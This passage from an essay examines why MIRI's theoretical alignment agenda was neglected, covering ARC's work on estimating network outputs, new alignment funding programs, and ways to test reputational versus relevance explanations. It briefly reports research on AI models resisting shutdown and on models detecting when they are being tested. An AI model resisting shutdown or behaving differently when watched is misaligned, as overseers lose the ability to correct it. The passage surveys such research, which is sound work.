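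The other closely related agenda is that of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded and returned to lead in 2026. ARC wants to predict what a neural network will do by reasoning about its internal structure instead of running it many times. If a model behaves dangerously on one input in a billion, a million random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of finding such an input. Someone who understood how the model produces its outputs might be able to estimate the danger without finding an example.

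*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for estimating the expected output of a simple type of neural network. The method calculates how certain statistics of the network's internal values change from one layer to the next. ARC's researchers showed, in theory and in experiments, that for very wide networks this is substantially more efficient than random sampling. The networks were untrained, with random weights, so the result is still far from applying to a trained language model.

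ARC is in effect studying logical uncertainty about neural networks. Here too, much of the problem stayed the same under new terms, such as "mechanistic estimation". ARC's paper credits the question of a general framework to Christiano and others in 2022. The new terms could reflect a wish to avoid MIRI's reputation, but they could also reflect the change of subject from statements of arithmetic to neural networks. Christiano also had no obvious need to hide a collaboration that was already public.

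ARC's neighboring theoretical program has also interested at least one prominent outsider with a low opinion of MIRI's research. Scott Aaronson had compared that research to theology, but Arb Research's list of work on ARC's agenda includes a 2025 paper he wrote with John Dunbar. ARC reports that its recent ideas have produced "a host of concrete technical problems", which is closer to what Aaronson had asked of alignment researchers.

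Christiano thinks the safety community undervalues this kind of work. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. Given those odds, even a sympathetic researcher could choose other work for reasons unrelated to MIRI.

### Who pays for theoretical alignment now

Theoretical alignment has much more money in 2026 than it did when Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's papers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project, an international grant program, in July 2025 with over £15 million. It offers up to £1 million to researchers from any discipline. By February 2026 its total funding had reached £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The program had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and awarded grants to 60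 projects.

The winners include professors with secure positions in older fields. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology will apply the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make the results of training more predictable. The program also helped pay for ARC's paper on wide networks. Some of the money goes to work outside theory. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, received support for five full-time researchers for two years to study whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them.

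About £5.6 million of the total came from OpenAI. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI explains that its current methods may not scale as it expects, in which case outside researchers doing "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" would be especially important. It mentions topics such as complexity theory and game theory. Another British agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), supports more abstract mathematics through its Safeguarded AI program. The teams listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* include specialists in category theory, a very general theory of mathematical structure, and in formal verification, which uses proofs to check software.

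The largest sum comes from Coefficient Giving, which used to fund MIRI. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million in base funding and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The base alone is more than 200 times what the same grantmaker gave MIRI in 2016. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called the commitment "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

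Resolution, a new organization trying to attract leading theorists, lists agent foundations and ARC's heuristic arguments among the areas it is excited about, and suggests that ideas from both could improve the training of existing language models. It evidently did not think the term "agent foundations" would put those theorists off. But Resolution expects to begin with only some of the areas on its list, so little or none of its funding may reach agent foundations. Arb Research's entry for agent foundations in 2025 listed no funder, though one may exist that did not appear in its public sources.

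This money doesn't mean that funders have changed their minds about MIRI, because Resolution plans to combine theory with experiments on neural networks, which MIRI's program mostly did not do. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, who helped develop learning from human feedback, and Daniel Murfet, who left a tenured position in mathematics. The founders say they expect to recruit strong theorists partly because of their leaders' scientific reputations. If they are right, reputation affects who joins an alignment organization, and MIRI's may well have deterred some recruits. Open Philanthropy made a larger claim, about researchers avoiding the subject altogether.

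### Closeness to MIRI and distance from deep learning

| Agenda | Connection to MIRI | Relation to deep learning | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Two authors had collaborated with MIRI | Part of how companies train models | Standard, with over 500 people on related training |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Cites MIRI but contrasts its own approach with MIRI's | Written for it | Widely cited |
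| Value alignment and corrigibility | MIRI named corrigibility and posed the shutdown problem | Began with small theoretical games | Established topics, with few full-time researchers on corrigibility |
| Learning-theoretic work and heuristic arguments | Shared questions and former collaborators | Mostly mathematics, some of it about neural networks | Very small teams with new sources of money |

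The agendas in the table that draw least on MIRI's methods and vocabulary have the most uptake, which seems to support Open Philanthropy. But ranking the agendas by their usefulness to people building neural networks gives almost the same order, so usefulness could also explain the pattern. A researcher who had never heard of MIRI would have had good reason to prefer human feedback to infra-Bayesianism. Distance from deep learning was also one of the advisers' reasons for doubting agent foundations in 2016.

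Corrigibility fits the reputational explanation worst. MIRI coined the word, posed the problem and published the first paper on it, yet a leading group at Berkeley took up the problem within two years and credited MIRI. Dewey had used the Berkeley work to make a similar point. This doesn't prove that MIRI's reputation did no harm, since more researchers might have worked on the problem if it had come from somewhere else. Russell's support may also have made the topic respectable in a way that MIRI could not. But fear of being associated with MIRI did not keep this useful problem out of the field.

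### Comparisons that could separate the two explanations

One way to investigate why the research was neglected is to follow a single topic as its relevance changes. In 2015 no AI system could have done much to resist shutdown, so the problem was theoretical. By 2026 researchers could test it on language models. That year *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, an ordinary journal in the field, published a paper by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish on shutdown resistance in some advanced models. *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a method for turning records of an AI agent's work into shutdown tests. It still cites MIRI's paper, as does other new work. If a proper count showed that research on shutdown grew quickly once experiments were possible, relevance would be the better explanation for the earlier neglect. The count would have to allow for overall growth in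 AI research and for changes in MIRI's reputation.

The opposite approach is to compare equally theoretical projects with and without ties to MIRI. The Alignment Project's applications would be suitable because AISI assessed them all for the same qualities, including relevance and feasibility. If proposals that cited MIRI's work or came from its former collaborators did worse than others with similar relevance scores, something besides relevance would explain the gap. Some of that gap might still reflect reviewers' reasonable doubts about MIRI's methods rather than prejudice. The comparison would also miss people who never applied.

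An experiment could test Open Philanthropy's claim more directly. Someone could send machine-learning researchers the same description of an alignment problem, tell a random half that it came from MIRI and the rest that it came from a university, and ask whether they would consider working on it. If 30% of one group and 20% of the other said yes, the experimenter would need about 300 replies in each group to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference. At the response rate of Field's survey, that would mean writing to nearly 6,000 people. The result would reflect what researchers think of MIRI now, after a best-selling book and years of public campaigning, and many who were choosing a research topic in 2016 settled on one long ago.
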